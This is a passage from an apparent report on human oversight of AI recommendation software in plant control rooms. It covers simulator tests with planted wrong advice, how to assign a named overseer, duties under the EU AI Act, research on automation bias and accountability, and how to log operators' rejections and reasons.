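Some results are more hopeful. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the 2024 meta-analysis found no overall effect in either direction among studies from 2022 and 2023. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) re-analysed the same papers and found tentative evidence of higher synergy where participants learned whether their decisions had been right. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), even Llama-3.1-8B, a small older language model, raised people's performance by 16 percentage points, and GPT-4o raised it by 24, but these gains are relative to people working alone.

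If an automatic protection or the next shift corrects the problem, an operator who accepted bad advice may never find out that it was bad. A plant can arrange for operators to get this feedback.

### Testing operators with planted errors

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast two ways of checking oversight. An auditor with a checklist can confirm that overseers have been told about automation bias, as the AI Act expects, and that a stop button exists. In an empirical test, the overseers supervise the system for a while, and testers count the errors the overseers catch. This test costs more and requires people who can run experiments, and it is unclear how often a company should repeat it after software updates or staff changes.

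A plant with a training simulator already has most of what it needs to measure wrong acceptances and wrong rejections. Process engineers would choose a set of upsets and write down the right action for each before anyone takes the test. In some runs, they would replace the software's advice with a plausible wrong recommendation that the simulated instruments contradict, such as advice to switch valves while the gas detector is sounding. Operators should know that errors may occur but not when. Reichenbach and colleagues told all participants to expect five blocks of work but ended the session after one or four, so that nobody could guess when the last test was coming.

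After each wrong recommendation, the trainer should stop the run and ask the operator which readings they checked and what those readings showed. The answers distinguish operators who did not check, those who checked but did not notice the problem, and those who noticed it but believed the software anyway. More time to check would directly help only the first group.

The number of runs depends on the precision the company wants. For large samples, the variance of d′ is roughly

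H(1 − H) / [n₁ φ(z(H))²] + F(1 − F) / [n₂ φ(z(F))²]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of wrong and right recommendations, and φ is the height of the standard normal curve. The table applies this to an operator with the H and F of the example.

| Wrong recommendations | Right recommendations | 95% margin for the share of errors caught | 95% margin for d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | ±30 points | ±1.3 |
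| 25 | 75 | ±19 points | ±0.8 |
| 50 | 150 | ±14 points | ±0.6 |
| 100 | 300 | ±10 points | ±0.4 |

A test with ten planted errors is too small to distinguish a good operator from a poor one, and the approximation is also unreliable at that size. About 50 wrong and 150 right recommendations would give a usable estimate. If each run takes 15 minutes, that would take 50 hours in the simulator, which is too long for one person but feasible for 20 operators doing ten runs each. The result would describe the crew as a whole, and its margin of error would be somewhat wider because decisions by the same person tend to be similar.

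Using frozen snapshots that take a minute or two each would make it practical to estimate error rates for individual operators. The results would probably overstate how well operators perform, though, because no other alarms compete for their attention. A company that only wants to know whether a crew meets a set standard can plant fewer wrong recommendations. If a crew catches 29 planted errors in a row, the company can be 95% confident that the crew misses fewer than one in ten errors of that kind under test conditions.

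Test conditions are also easier in another way. One recommendation in four is wrong in this design, against one in twenty in the example, so operators will be quicker to reject. A partial remedy is to take d′ from the simulator and F from reviewed records of live work, then calculate the live detection rate as

H = Φ(d′ + z(F))

where Φ converts a position on the normal curve back into a share. With a d′ of 1.8 and an F of 2%, H is again 40%. This works only if d′ stays the same when errors are rare. Becker and colleagues found that more frequent targets improved sensitivity and left the criterion alone, so the live figure could well be lower.

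The planted errors also have to resemble the errors that matter. In one of Becker and colleagues' experiments, frequently showing people extra targets of one kind raised detection of that kind from 70.5% to 78.9%. Detection of a second kind, which appeared in only a fifth of the extra trials, hardly changed. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found a similar pattern among 24 participants in a process simulation, described in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*. People who had experienced missed alarms in training became better at noticing faults that the aid failed to report, but no better at rejecting a wrong diagnosis. A plant should therefore test missed faults, wrong diagnoses and wrong actions separately.

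### Planted errors in live work

To test screeners during live work, X-ray machines at airports in many countries sometimes add a false image of a gun or explosive to the scan of a real bag. A screener who spots it learns at once that it was a test. Managers use the results to monitor performance and send weak screeners for more training. Becker and colleagues cite research in which airports with this system detected more threats than airports without it.

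The practice is much harder to defend in a control room. A false image does not alter the bag, but an operator who accepts a false recommendation may open a real valve. Software could intercept the command, but the interception would then be a safety-critical function that can fail. Even a harmless test takes the operator's attention, and a real upset can start during it. If the company ran the tests only in quiet periods to avoid this, it would learn little about how operators handle recommendations during upsets.

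Operators who know that some advice is fake may also reject good advice. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* notes that bursts of frequent targets improved detection but also increased false alarms. In the invented upset, an operator who suspects a test might wait for the real recommendation while the flow to the reactor keeps falling. Testing may also be unfair, because a company could use the results to discipline people who had no chance to prepare or object.

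A safer option is to replay recent upsets in the simulator soon after the shift that handled them, altering the AI's advice in some of the replays. The operators then work with a simulation of their own plant and its current software, and a wrong acceptance does no harm. Live tests, if appropriate at all, should be limited to work that is not urgent and does not directly control equipment, such as reviewing the next day's switching plan for an electricity network, where a colleague can reveal the planted error before anyone acts on it.

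## Assigning responsibility to a named person

Even a crew that catches most planted errors in a simulator needs someone on every shift whose job is to catch real ones. If that job belongs to everyone in the control room, each person can assume a colleague is doing it. The deployer can prevent this by naming one person for each shift.

### What an assignment contains

The designated person needs to know which software they oversee, when their duty starts and ends, and what they may do without approval. For the reactor in the hypothetical upset, the company could write the assignment like this.

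| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Person | The night-shift supervisor, by name, and a named deputy |
| System | The software that ranks actions for the reactor feed |
| Period | From 22:00 until the morning supervisor accepts the handover |
| Competence | Has passed a simulator test with wrong recommendations, and knows that the software does not use the gas detector |
| Authority | May reject any recommendation, shut the reactor down or switch the software off without permission |
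| Time | Has no duties outside the control room during an upset |
| Support | Can call a process engineer at any hour |

The entry on competence is specific because a supervisor who sees "switch to the backup valve" at the top of the list might assume that the software has already accounted for the gas detector.

The European Data Protection Supervisor's *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (2025) recommends training operators on how the system works, what they may do with its output and how to regain control. It also recommends showing them cases in which the system was wrong. This fits the life-support experiment, in which students who had seen the aid fail were less likely to follow a wrong diagnosis.

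### Handover, absence and disagreement

At a handover, the outgoing person should explain which recommendations are still open, which ones the shift rejected and why, and which instruments are unreliable. They stay responsible until the incoming person says they have taken over. During an upset, it is usually better to delay the handover until the plant is stable, because a newcomer would have to rely heavily on the software's own summary of events.

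The 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania involved a gap of this kind. Elish (2019) recounts in *Moral Crumple Zones* that a routine test two days earlier had left valves closed that should have been open. No control room indicator showed their position, and nobody noticed they were closed. A handover list should therefore include equipment that is out of its normal position, even if the screens show no problem.

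The company also has to decide what happens when neither the designated person nor the deputy is available. It could hide the ranking and leave the trends and alarms on the screen, as long as the crew regularly practises without the ranking. Otherwise the operators would lose the software's help when they were no longer used to working without it.

The operator and supervisor may also disagree. Suppose the gas detector is sounding and the operator wants to shut down, while the supervisor trusts the ranking and wants to switch valves. A sensible rule lets either of them order a shutdown but requires both to agree before turning off an automatic protection. At Three Mile Island, operators who misread the situation shut off emergency pumps that had started automatically. The rule will cause some needless shutdowns, but those do far less harm than switching valves during a leak.

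Only one person should operate the controls at a time, and everyone should know who it is. On Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, one pilot pushed his control stick forward while another pulled his back. Elish notes that the sticks gave no feedback about what the other pilot was doing. A supervisor who takes over from an operator should say so aloud, and from then on the supervisor answers for the decision.

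### What the AI Act requires of the deployer

Article 26(2) of the AI Act, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, requires deployers of high-risk AI systems to assign human oversight to natural persons who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A natural person is a human being, so a company cannot comply by assigning oversight to a department.

The list does not mention time. An overseer without time to check a recommendation can make little use of competence or authority, so a careful deployer would treat time as part of the necessary support.

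Article 26(3) leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when implementing the oversight measures the provider has indicated. A company running a plant can therefore assign oversight to an operator, a supervisor or several people with different tasks. Under Article 26(7), an employer must also inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. That would be a good time to discuss the assignment, before anyone has to carry it out in an emergency.

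*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those that are high-risk because of their connection with regulated products.

The same regulation softened Article 4, on AI literacy, which covers all AI systems, not just high-risk ones. Providers and deployers previously had to ensure the AI literacy of their staff. Since 27 July 2026, they have had to take measures to support its development, but under the new text they need not guarantee any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers explained that a strict duty did not suit every kind of company and burdened smaller ones.

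If the ranking software is not high-risk, a suitable course may now be enough to satisfy Article 4, even if one operator learns little from it. For a high-risk system, Article 26(2), which the amendment left unchanged, requires the designated person to have the necessary competence, so taking a course without learning enough from it would not be enough.

A certificate of attendance is weaker evidence of competence than results from a simulator test with planted errors. Bauer (2026) likewise writes in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* that proof that someone was assigned and trained is a poor proxy for their ability to override a wrong output. Bauer runs a compliance firm and so has a commercial interest in the subject.

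### Whether the law requires a name

The AI Act expressly requires a record of who checked an individual result only for remote biometric identification, which means recognising people at a distance, for instance by their faces. The logs of these systems must identify the people who verified a match, according to Article 12(3)(d) in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's copy of the Act with the July changes marked. Article 14(5) generally requires at least two people to verify the match separately before the deployer acts on it.

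The Act mentions other individuals, but none of them has the job of accepting or rejecting recommendations in a control room. Responsible persons sign the provider's test reports. The person who signs the declaration that the system conforms to the Act gives their name and function. A person who enters a system in the EU database on a company's behalf must also give their name.

In practice, a deployer will still need to be able to name the person responsible. A company that could not tell an inspector who was overseeing the software at a given time would struggle to show that it had assigned oversight to anyone. It could use a shift rota to identify that person, without recording a name in the log of every decision. Other laws may require more, since Article 26(3) does not affect the deployer's other duties under EU and national law.

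### Four meanings of "responsible"

People often call the designated person "responsible" for the AI system without saying what they mean. The word has at least four meanings, and a different person can be responsible in each sense. Suppose the line in the hypothetical upset was leaking, the operator followed the recommendation to switch valves, and more liquid escaped.

| Meaning | In the invented upset |
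|---|---|
| Doing the task | The operator had to respond to the alarm, and the designated person had to oversee the software |
| Answering for it | The operator explains the decision to switch, and the engineer who approved the model explains why it left out the gas detector |
| Moral blame | Possibly nobody in the control room deserves any, if the detector was silent |
| Legal liability | The plant company, the provider or both may have to pay, depending on the law and their contract |

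An operator can fully explain a mistake and deserve no blame for it. A company can owe compensation even if none of its employees did anything wrong. Article 26(2) deals with responsibility for a task, because it requires the deployer to assign one to people. It does not determine who deserves blame or who must pay for the damage.

Other laws determine who pays for harm, and they are changing too. Bauer notes that the European Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025. A revised Product Liability Directive remains, and member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law. It includes duties to disclose evidence and lets courts presume in some cases that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. These rules concern claims over defective products, so they still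 apply to a provider when the plant company has named an overseer.

### When it is fair to hold a person responsible

The usual argument starts from the idea that it is unfair to blame people for harm they could not have foreseen or prevented. An operator needs knowledge to foresee harm, and preventing it takes some control over the process and enough time and authority to use that control. If any of these is missing, the blame should pass to whoever ought to have provided it.

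The EDPS takes a related list of conditions for effective oversight from work by Sterz and colleagues. The overseer needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, the freedom to override the system and intentions that fit the role. Three of these four conditions are also reasonable conditions for blaming the overseer.

Each condition can be tried on the operator who switched valves while the line was leaking.

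The operator's responsibility depends partly on what they could have known. If the gas detector sounded and its reading was on the screen, the operator could have known that a leak was likely. If it stayed silent, a leak appeared very unlikely and switching was the best choice on the evidence, so the bad outcome is no reason to blame the operator. If the detector sounded only in a building across the site, the people who designed the control room have more to explain than the operator.

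The operator could have shut the reactor down, but had no control over the software's ranking because they could not connect the detector to the software or correct the probability of a leak. It is fair to ask the operator why they accepted the recommendation, but someone else has to explain why the software made it.

Suppose that checking the detector takes 20 seconds. An operator who gets one alarm a minute has time to do it. If five alarms arrive in that minute, the operator has 12 seconds for each, and checking the detector for one would take time from another. The company controls the number of alarms and the number of people on shift, so it is responsible for this shortage of time.

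An operator who needs a manager's approval for a shutdown but cannot reach the manager lacks the authority to prevent harm. The same may be true if the rules let the operator order a shutdown but the last person to do so was reprimanded.

One objection is that these conditions offer an easy excuse, because an operator under pressure can nearly always claim to have lacked information or time. An operator who skipped the training, or who knew for weeks that the detector was broken and did not report it, cannot fairly plead ignorance. An investigation should therefore look at what both operators and managers did before the upset as well as during it. At Three Mile Island, the pipe that workers were trying to clear when the accident began had caused trouble for weeks, and management had kept the reactor running.

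The conditions are more useful to a company if it applies them before an accident. If the person it plans to designate would fail one of them on an ordinary night shift, the company should change the assignment.

### Authority that exists only on paper

One common false assumption about oversight, according to the EDPS, is that operators have the authority to decide. Operators may accept a recommendation because they fear the consequences of overriding software that turns out to be right. They may also feel unqualified to challenge software that handles complex data.

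One of the paper's examples is a system that Polish employment offices used from 2014 to 2019 to sort job seekers into three categories. Advisers could formally override the result, but they had heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to intervene. Some local managers also discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from their superiors.

The EDPS also cites an audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that assesses the risk of domestic violence. The audit found that police officers followed the system's recommendation in 95% of cases. That figure alone does not show that the officers lacked authority, since the recommendations may have been good.

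These examples come from public offices, and the pressure in a plant could be worse. Everyone can immediately see the cost of a needless shutdown, but the accounts don't show the losses avoided when a shutdown prevents an accident.

The act-or-hold threshold from the tests of language models also shows, with blame in place of cost, how fear could change an operator's decision. If operators wanted only to minimise the blame they expect, they would shut down when the probability of a leak was above

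p* = blame for a needless shutdown / (blame for a needless shutdown + blame for following wrong advice)

The company would want a shutdown once the probability of a leak passed about 17%. If the operator expects equal blame for a needless shutdown and for failing to shut down during a leak, their threshold for shutting down, p*, is 50%. If they expect five times as much blame for a needless shutdown, p* rises to 83%. They would then switch valves instead of shutting down even with the gas detector sounding, because the probability of a leak is 82%, just below p*.

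Real operators also care about their own safety and their colleagues', so few would follow this formula exactly. Still, it suggests that a written right to reject recommendations is not enough. The company should also promise not to discipline anyone for a shutdown that the readings supported at the time, and should keep that promise even when the shutdown proves unnecessary.

### The moral crumple zone

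Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a situation in which a person with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when it fails. The front of a car crumples in a crash to protect the people inside, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human.

Three Mile Island is one of Elish's two main cases. Maintenance workers trying to clear a blocked pipe accidentally cut off the water that carried heat away from the reactor's cooling circuit. The reactor shut itself down and a relief valve opened, as designed, but the valve then jammed open and cooling water drained away. The operators had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor and had to infer it from another tank. That tank stayed full, so they concluded there was too much water and shut off the pumps. More than a third of the uranium core melted.

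Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran a headline blaming the accident mainly on human error. The presidential commission that investigated it found problems throughout the organisation, but wrote that without human failures the accident would have been a minor incident. Elish accepts that the operators made matters worse, but objects that this account gave too little weight to the people who designed the control room, ran the plant and regulated it.

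Rules can produce the same result in aviation. A US regulation makes the pilot in command "directly responsible" for operating the aircraft, and it has not changed for decades, even though autopilots now do much of the flying. Under the certification rules that Elish describes, an autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. If the pilot then fails to cope, only the pilot can officially be said to have failed.

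AI recommendations could lead to a similar finding. Suppose a provider's instructions state that 5% of recommendations will be wrong and that an operator must check each one. If the operator misses an error, the software has still performed as described, but the operator has not met the instructions, even if no one could check every recommendation during an alarm flood.

Elish's evidence is limited to a few famous accidents, which she studied mostly through press coverage and official reports, and it concerns public blame, not legal liability. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The blame went to the software and the manufacturer. The technicians had no way of seeing the fault, and investigators had been looking into the accidents for months before they became public. A plant explosion is more like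 Three Mile Island, because it is sudden and public and journalists immediately want to know who was at the controls.

If a company names no one, everyone could disown the decision. The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum calls this the "problem of many hands", and the Therac-25 is one of her examples. So many programmers and executives had worked on the machine that it was hard to see what any key individual was responsible for. Cummings warns in *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* that users' accountability could also erode if the software weakens their sense of moral agency.

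The two positions can be reconciled. The argument about many hands supports naming people who do the task and answer for it, while Elish is concerned with who takes the blame. A company can require the designated person to explain a decision without treating the explanation as an admission of fault. It should also name the engineer who approved the loss figures and the manager who set the staffing, so that an investigator finds more than the operator's name.

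The EDPS writes that supervisors of automated systems, including those in industrial control rooms, should not become scapegoats. If someone misses a critical alert, it recommends that investigators ask why the system allowed so many alerts and why the procedures gave so little help, instead of asking why that person did not stop the accident.

### Whether accountability makes people check

A company might hope that a named person will also check more carefully. Knowing that automation can fail does not seem to be enough to make people do so. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did a simplified flying task, half of them with an automated monitor. Those with the monitor knew that it could make mistakes and that their other instruments were always right. The monitor gave six instructions that the instruments contradicted, and the students followed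 an average of 3.92. Almost a quarter followed all six, and only one student followed none.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested accountability as a remedy in a study published in 2000. People who had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions made fewer errors of this kind. Wilkins, in a later thesis on accountability in work with automation, cites the study as evidence that accountability can improve performance. But Wilkins notes that most research on accountability has looked at people dealing with other people, and that surprisingly little has looked at modern technology.

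The result for professionals is less encouraging. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues put airline pilots through simulated flights and told some of them that they would be accountable. This had no significant effect on their performance. However, pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation against other information more often and made fewer errors. In *The ameliorating effects of accountability on automation bias*, Burdick, Skitka and colleagues (1996) tried accountability with two groups of people and also looked at whether they felt accountable.

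Pilots already answer for the lives of their passengers, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little. Careful pilots may also both check more and feel more accountable simply because they are careful. The team found the association only after the experiment, so it cannot establish whether the feeling causes the checking. Control-room operators probably resemble pilots more than they resemble students. Putting an experienced operator's name on a rota may therefore change their behaviour very little, and the main benefit would be the time and authority that come with the assignment.

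The effect of accountability also depends on what people have to answer for. The EDPS describes an experiment by the European Commission's research centre with 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending. Some received recommendations from an AI system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system without that safeguard. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. In Australia's automated welfare-debt scheme, known as Robodebt, many employees approved debt notices without a proper review because their targets rewarded volume. If a plant judges its operators by production, accountability could make them less willing to shut it down.

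Accountability might also make people follow the software defensively, because they can easily say afterwards that "the system recommended it". The evidence for this comes mainly from workplaces and interviews, including the Polish offices and the trauma clinicians who worried about going against the AI. The accountability experiments measured how many errors people made and did not separate fear of blame from other causes.

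A plant could use its simulator to test whether crews accept recommendations to avoid having to explain themselves. Half the crews would have to explain every rejection to a manager afterwards, and the other half would have to explain a random sample of all their decisions. Both groups would get the same mixture of right and wrong recommendations. If the first group accepted more of the wrong ones, the rule of explaining every rejection would be encouraging over-reliance. Until such a test is done, asking crews to explain some acceptances as well as rejections is the safer policy, because they then can't count on avoiding questions by agreeing with the software.

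### Dividing responsibility

*AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a paper from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, traces automation bias to users, technical design and organisations. If an operator accepts bad advice, people at all three levels may have contributed. The following division makes each party responsible for what it can control.

| Party | What it does | What it answers for |
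|---|---|---|
| Provider | Builds the software and explains its limits and the oversight it needs | Causes missing from the model, and a screen that hides contrary evidence |
| Deployer | Chooses the software, assigns its overseers and monitors its use | Using the software where it does not fit, and unreliable instruments |
| Manager | Sets staffing, training and the rules for shutdowns | Overseers who lack time, competence or real authority |
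| Designated person | Watches how the software performs and stops it if necessary | Leaving it on after clear signs that it is failing |
| Operator | Checks the readings and decides what to do | Ignoring a contrary reading that they had time to see |

Article 17 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to have an accountability framework that sets out the responsibilities of its management and staff. Article 26 has no equivalent requirement for deployers, so the company running the plant has to decide for itself how to divide responsibility between the manager and the operator.

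The company also needs someone who can carry out its duties under Article 26(5). A deployer that has reason to think that using the system as instructed may present a risk, as defined in the Act, must suspend its use and inform the provider or distributor and the authorities without undue delay. An operator on a night shift may be the first to see such a risk, and should be able to switch the software off immediately and leave the notifications to a manager.

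Under Article 25, a plant company takes on the provider's duties if it substantially modifies a high-risk system and the system remains high-risk, or if it gives an ordinary AI system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. An engineer who adapts production-planning software to advise on leaks could give the company these duties without intending to. The original provider must then share what it knows about the software's limitations and failures, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should turn the software into a high-risk system.

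In the hypothetical upset, responsibility depends partly on how busy the operator was when the detector sounded. If the operator had a minute to look at it, they have to explain why they switched valves. If five other alarms were waiting, the manager has to explain the staffing and the alarm load. In both cases, the provider and the engineer who approved the model have to explain why the software ranked the actions without using the detector.

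## Recording rejections and corrections

Nobody can establish afterwards what the software recommended, why the operator accepted or rejected it, or how busy the operator was when the detector sounded, unless the control room recorded these details at the time.

### The record, field by field

Suppose the operator in the invented upset heard the gas detector, rejected the first recommendation and shut the reactor down. A useful record of that decision could look like this.

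| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Times | Flow alarm 02:14:05; ranking appears 02:14:08; gas detector sounds 02:14:20; operator orders shutdown 02:14:51 |
| Data the software used | Flow and valve position over the last ten minutes, but not the gas detector |
| Data the operator could see | The same trends, the gas detector and two other active alarms |
| Version | Model 4.2, the loss table of 3 March, screen layout 7 |
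| Ranked list as displayed | 1. Switch to the backup valve (52); 2. Shut down (80); 3. Inspect the sensor first (97.5) |
| Action taken | Rejected item 1 and shut the reactor down |
| Who decided | Console operator, code 17, who could order a shutdown without approval and had about four minutes to decide; the night-shift supervisor was the designated person |
| Reason | "A reading contradicts it: gas detector on the feed line sounding", entered at 03:05 |
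| Later outcome | Maintenance found a leaking flange at 04:10; loss from the shutdown 80; loss from switching not observed |

The times are only useful if the clocks agree. The detector sounded 31 seconds before the shutdown, so a 40-second difference between two systems' clocks could make it look as if the operator shut down before there was any sign of gas. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), draft international standard 24970 on logging, recommends that log entries follow the order of events where technically feasible.

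The version has to cover the loss table and the screen as well as the model, because a change to any of them can change what the operator sees. The record should also store the list itself, because an engineer who reruns the software months later may get a different ranking, especially from a language model, whose answers can vary from one run to the next. A screenshot is a simple way to do this, and the ISO/IEC draft accepts screenshots as log entries.

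The timing of the operator's reason matters too. This operator gave it an hour before anyone found the leak, so knowledge of the outcome cannot have influenced it.

The record of a correction needs to include both the recommended value and the value the operator entered. If the formaldehyde-plant software recommends a nitrogen flow of 5.6 cubic metres per hour and the operator enters 5.0, a log with only the 5.0 doesn't show that they differed. When an operator undoes an action, the new record should refer to the original one and give the time between them, because the process was reacting to the first action during that time.

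Driouich, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *ComplianceAtlas*, derive a shorter list of fields from the AI Act: the system's identity, the time, a reference to the input, the output, the operator's identity and any risk flags. They also look for a link to the system version. The list is their interpretation of the Act, whose text does not specify these fields. An engineer could use them to reconstruct what the software did, but judging the operator's decision also requires the other readings on the screen, the reason for the decision and its outcome.

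### Why acceptances belong in the record

A company that records only rejections, because they are unusual, would miss the most dangerous event, the acceptance of wrong advice, which looks like normal work. In the earlier example of 1,000 recommendations, the operator rejected 39 and accepted 961. A log of rejections would include the 20 errors the operator caught but omit the 30 that the operator accepted. The company also couldn't calculate error rates from such a log.

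The record should distinguish accepting a recommendation from two similar cases. An operator may switch to the backup valve before the list appears, in which case the software had no influence on the decision. An operator may also ignore the list and do nothing. CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft European standard prEN 18229-1, defines an event broadly enough to include an expected change that does not occur, so a recommendation that nobody answered could have its own log entry.

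The software should create these entries automatically. Driouich and colleagues count manual logging, or logging only a sample of events, as a compliance gap. An operator who has just accepted advice during an alarm flood also has no reason to stop and log the decision.

### What a log of clicks can prove

An ordinary log would contain the same entry for two operators who each press "accept", even if one had four minutes and full authority to shut down, while the other had three seconds and needed approval from a manager who was not answering the phone.

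Janssen (2026), in *From Runtime Records to Legal Findings*, argues that a record can establish a legally relevant fact only if it classifies events in the categories the law uses and contains the relationship on which the fact depends. For example, whether a person was able to intervene depends on whether they had the authority and enough time at the moment of decision. A log showing only that an action took place at 02:14 and was permitted cannot establish either. Protecting the log against tampering does not supply the missing information. Janssen predicts that adding more entries of the same kind will bring less and less benefit.

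This is why the record above includes the operator's authority and the four minutes. Janssen argues only for the minimum a record must contain, so a record that meets both conditions can still be false or incomplete. The argument so far rests on reasoning from examples. Janssen has planned an experiment in which three panels of experts would try to answer the same questions, the first from a bare log, the second from a log with links between events, and the third from a log with both links and legal categories. If the first panel did as well as the third on questions about how events are related, the theory would be wrong or trivial for that setting.

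Showing that the operator considered the advice is harder still. If checking the gas detector takes 20 seconds and the operator accepted after two, the log is good evidence that they did not check it, but a 40-second delay doesn't prove that they did, because they may have been answering the telephone. A log of opened displays doesn't prove they considered the advice either, as the life-support simulation showed. A reason that cites a particular reading is better evidence, provided the operator gave it before knowing the outcome.

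### Codes, free text and debriefing

The company can ask operators to give their reasons by choosing from a short list of codes, writing a sentence, or talking to an engineer later. Codes are quick and easy to count, and they are most useful when each one leads to a different kind of follow-up.

| Reason code | What to investigate |
|---|---|
| A reading contradicts it | Whether the software should use that reading |
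| The equipment is unavailable | Whether the software receives the current equipment status |
| Another cause is more likely | Missing causes and wrong probabilities |
| The costs are wrong | The loss table |
| No time to check | Alarm load and staffing |
| Other | The written explanation |

Most of the evidence on how people complete such fields comes from medicine. Prescribing software warns doctors about allergies, doses and drug interactions, and often asks for a reason when they override a warning. *Structured override reasons for drug-drug interaction alerts in electronic health records* (Wright et al., 2019) compared ten US sites and found that they offered between 3 and 100 reason codes, some unrelated to drug interactions. Three kinds of reason accounted for 78% of all overrides: the doctor would monitor the patient or take precautions, the interaction was not clinically significant,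 or the benefit outweighed the risk. A list of 100 codes is therefore unlikely to be much more informative than a list of six.

A code may also be untrue. Slight and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined 121 appropriate overrides for which the doctor had chosen "will monitor as recommended". The patients' charts showed that the doctor had done so in only 43 cases. Some doctors may have forgotten, and others may have picked whichever code closed the window. In either case, the software treated a stated intention as an explanation for the override.

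An override is not reliable evidence that the warning was wrong. In *Overrides of medication-related clinical decision support alerts in outpatients*, Nanji and colleagues (2014) reviewed a sample of overrides and judged about 53% of them appropriate. The share varied widely by type of advice, from 12% for advice about patients with poor kidney function to 92% for allergy warnings.

These percentages should not be applied to control rooms. A prescribing warning interrupts a doctor who has already chosen a drug, whereas ranking software proposes an action to someone who may not have decided. Doctors also see many warnings of little value and get used to dismissing them, while plant upsets are rarer and operators have more reason to remember them. The finding that people choose convenient codes probably does apply to control rooms, because it results from time pressure and having to fill in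 a form before continuing work. Plants have the advantage that their control systems can often check the reason an operator gives. If an operator writes "watching the pressure", the log can at least show whether they opened the pressure display.

Free text can capture a cause that nobody put on the list, but an engineer has to read every entry, and an operator at the end of a night shift may write only "not needed". In a debriefing, the engineer can learn much more by asking what the operator saw and expected to happen. Hindsight can distort the answers, however, because people who know how an event ended tend to overestimate how predictable it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in the 1970s. The engineer should therefore replay the trends up to the moment of decision and ask about them before discussing the outcome.

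It is reasonable to ask operators for one reason code and an optional sentence once the plant is stable, with no code preselected. Engineers can then debrief operators after the most serious upsets and a random sample of the others, including some in which the operator accepted the advice.

### What the AI Act requires

Article 12 of the AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. An article by the German electrical engineering association VDE, *EU AI Act* (2025), summarises the three purposes of these logs: to help identify emerging risks and substantial modifications, to let the provider follow the system's performance after sale, and to let the deployer monitor its operation.

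The article does not mention rejections or the reasons for them. But a deployer would find it hard to monitor a recommender without knowing which recommendations its operators refused, so any system that has to meet the third purpose should log rejections. The case for requiring operators to give a reason is weaker, because an engineer could monitor the system by comparing its advice with what happened, although this would take longer.

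Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26(6) requires deployers, to keep the automatically generated logs under their control. The retention period must suit the system's purpose and last at least six months, unless other EU or national law, particularly on data protection, provides otherwise. If the ranking software runs on the provider's servers, the plant company may control very little of the log, so the contract should specify what each party keeps. A debriefing note probably does not count as an automatically generated log.

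Six months is short for learning from rare mistakes. A plant with one upset a week would collect 26 recommendations in that time, and if 5% are wrong, the records would contain only one or two errors. It is also short for settling disputes. Under the revised Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and the company responsible. CEN's draft standard goes beyond the minimum when a hazard can cause irreversible harm. The logs must then be kept until someone can identify the harm and trace its source. For a reactor that can injure people, this could mean several years.

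### The two logging standards

A company that wants more detail than Article 12 provides will eventually have two standards to consult. According to *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026), ISO/IEC 24970 contains the international technical specification, and prEN 18229-1 refers to it and links it to the requirements of the AI Act.

The international draft names a "user override event" as one type of log entry. It also treats a person's approval as a decision that a log can include, so acceptances can be recorded too. According to VDE, human interventions are one of the draft's three triggers for logging, and entries should include user identities where privacy permits. In the European draft, traceability means being able to reconstruct how the AI system was functioning, so that an authority or the provider can verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed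 within its intended purpose. This is narrower than an oversight reviewer would want, because a company could achieve it without recording why any operator rejected a recommendation.

CEN had not published prEN 18229-1 by early December 2026, as far as public listings show. It sent the draft to its national members for comment on 28 May 2026 and gives 30 May 2027 as the publication date, but the standard could appear sooner. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure in which a draft that receives a positive response can skip the final vote, and the committee deals with the comments in the next version. The first edition might therefore contain weaknesses that reviewers have already pointed out.

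The status of ISO/IEC 24970 is less clear. It had reached its final draft by June 2026, and Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a Luxembourg government data sheet, still listed it as under development in July. In November, DIN's project page for the planned German edition, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), numbered the international standard "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication in 2026. But a catalogue entry for ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* still listed it as a final draft in early December. DIN also still listed the European version as a draft.

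Neither document yet gives a company a presumption of conformity with the AI Act, because that requires a citation in the EU's Official Journal. A company designing its records now can use the drafts as a guide but should make it easy to add fields later.

### What goes wrong when rejections retrain the software

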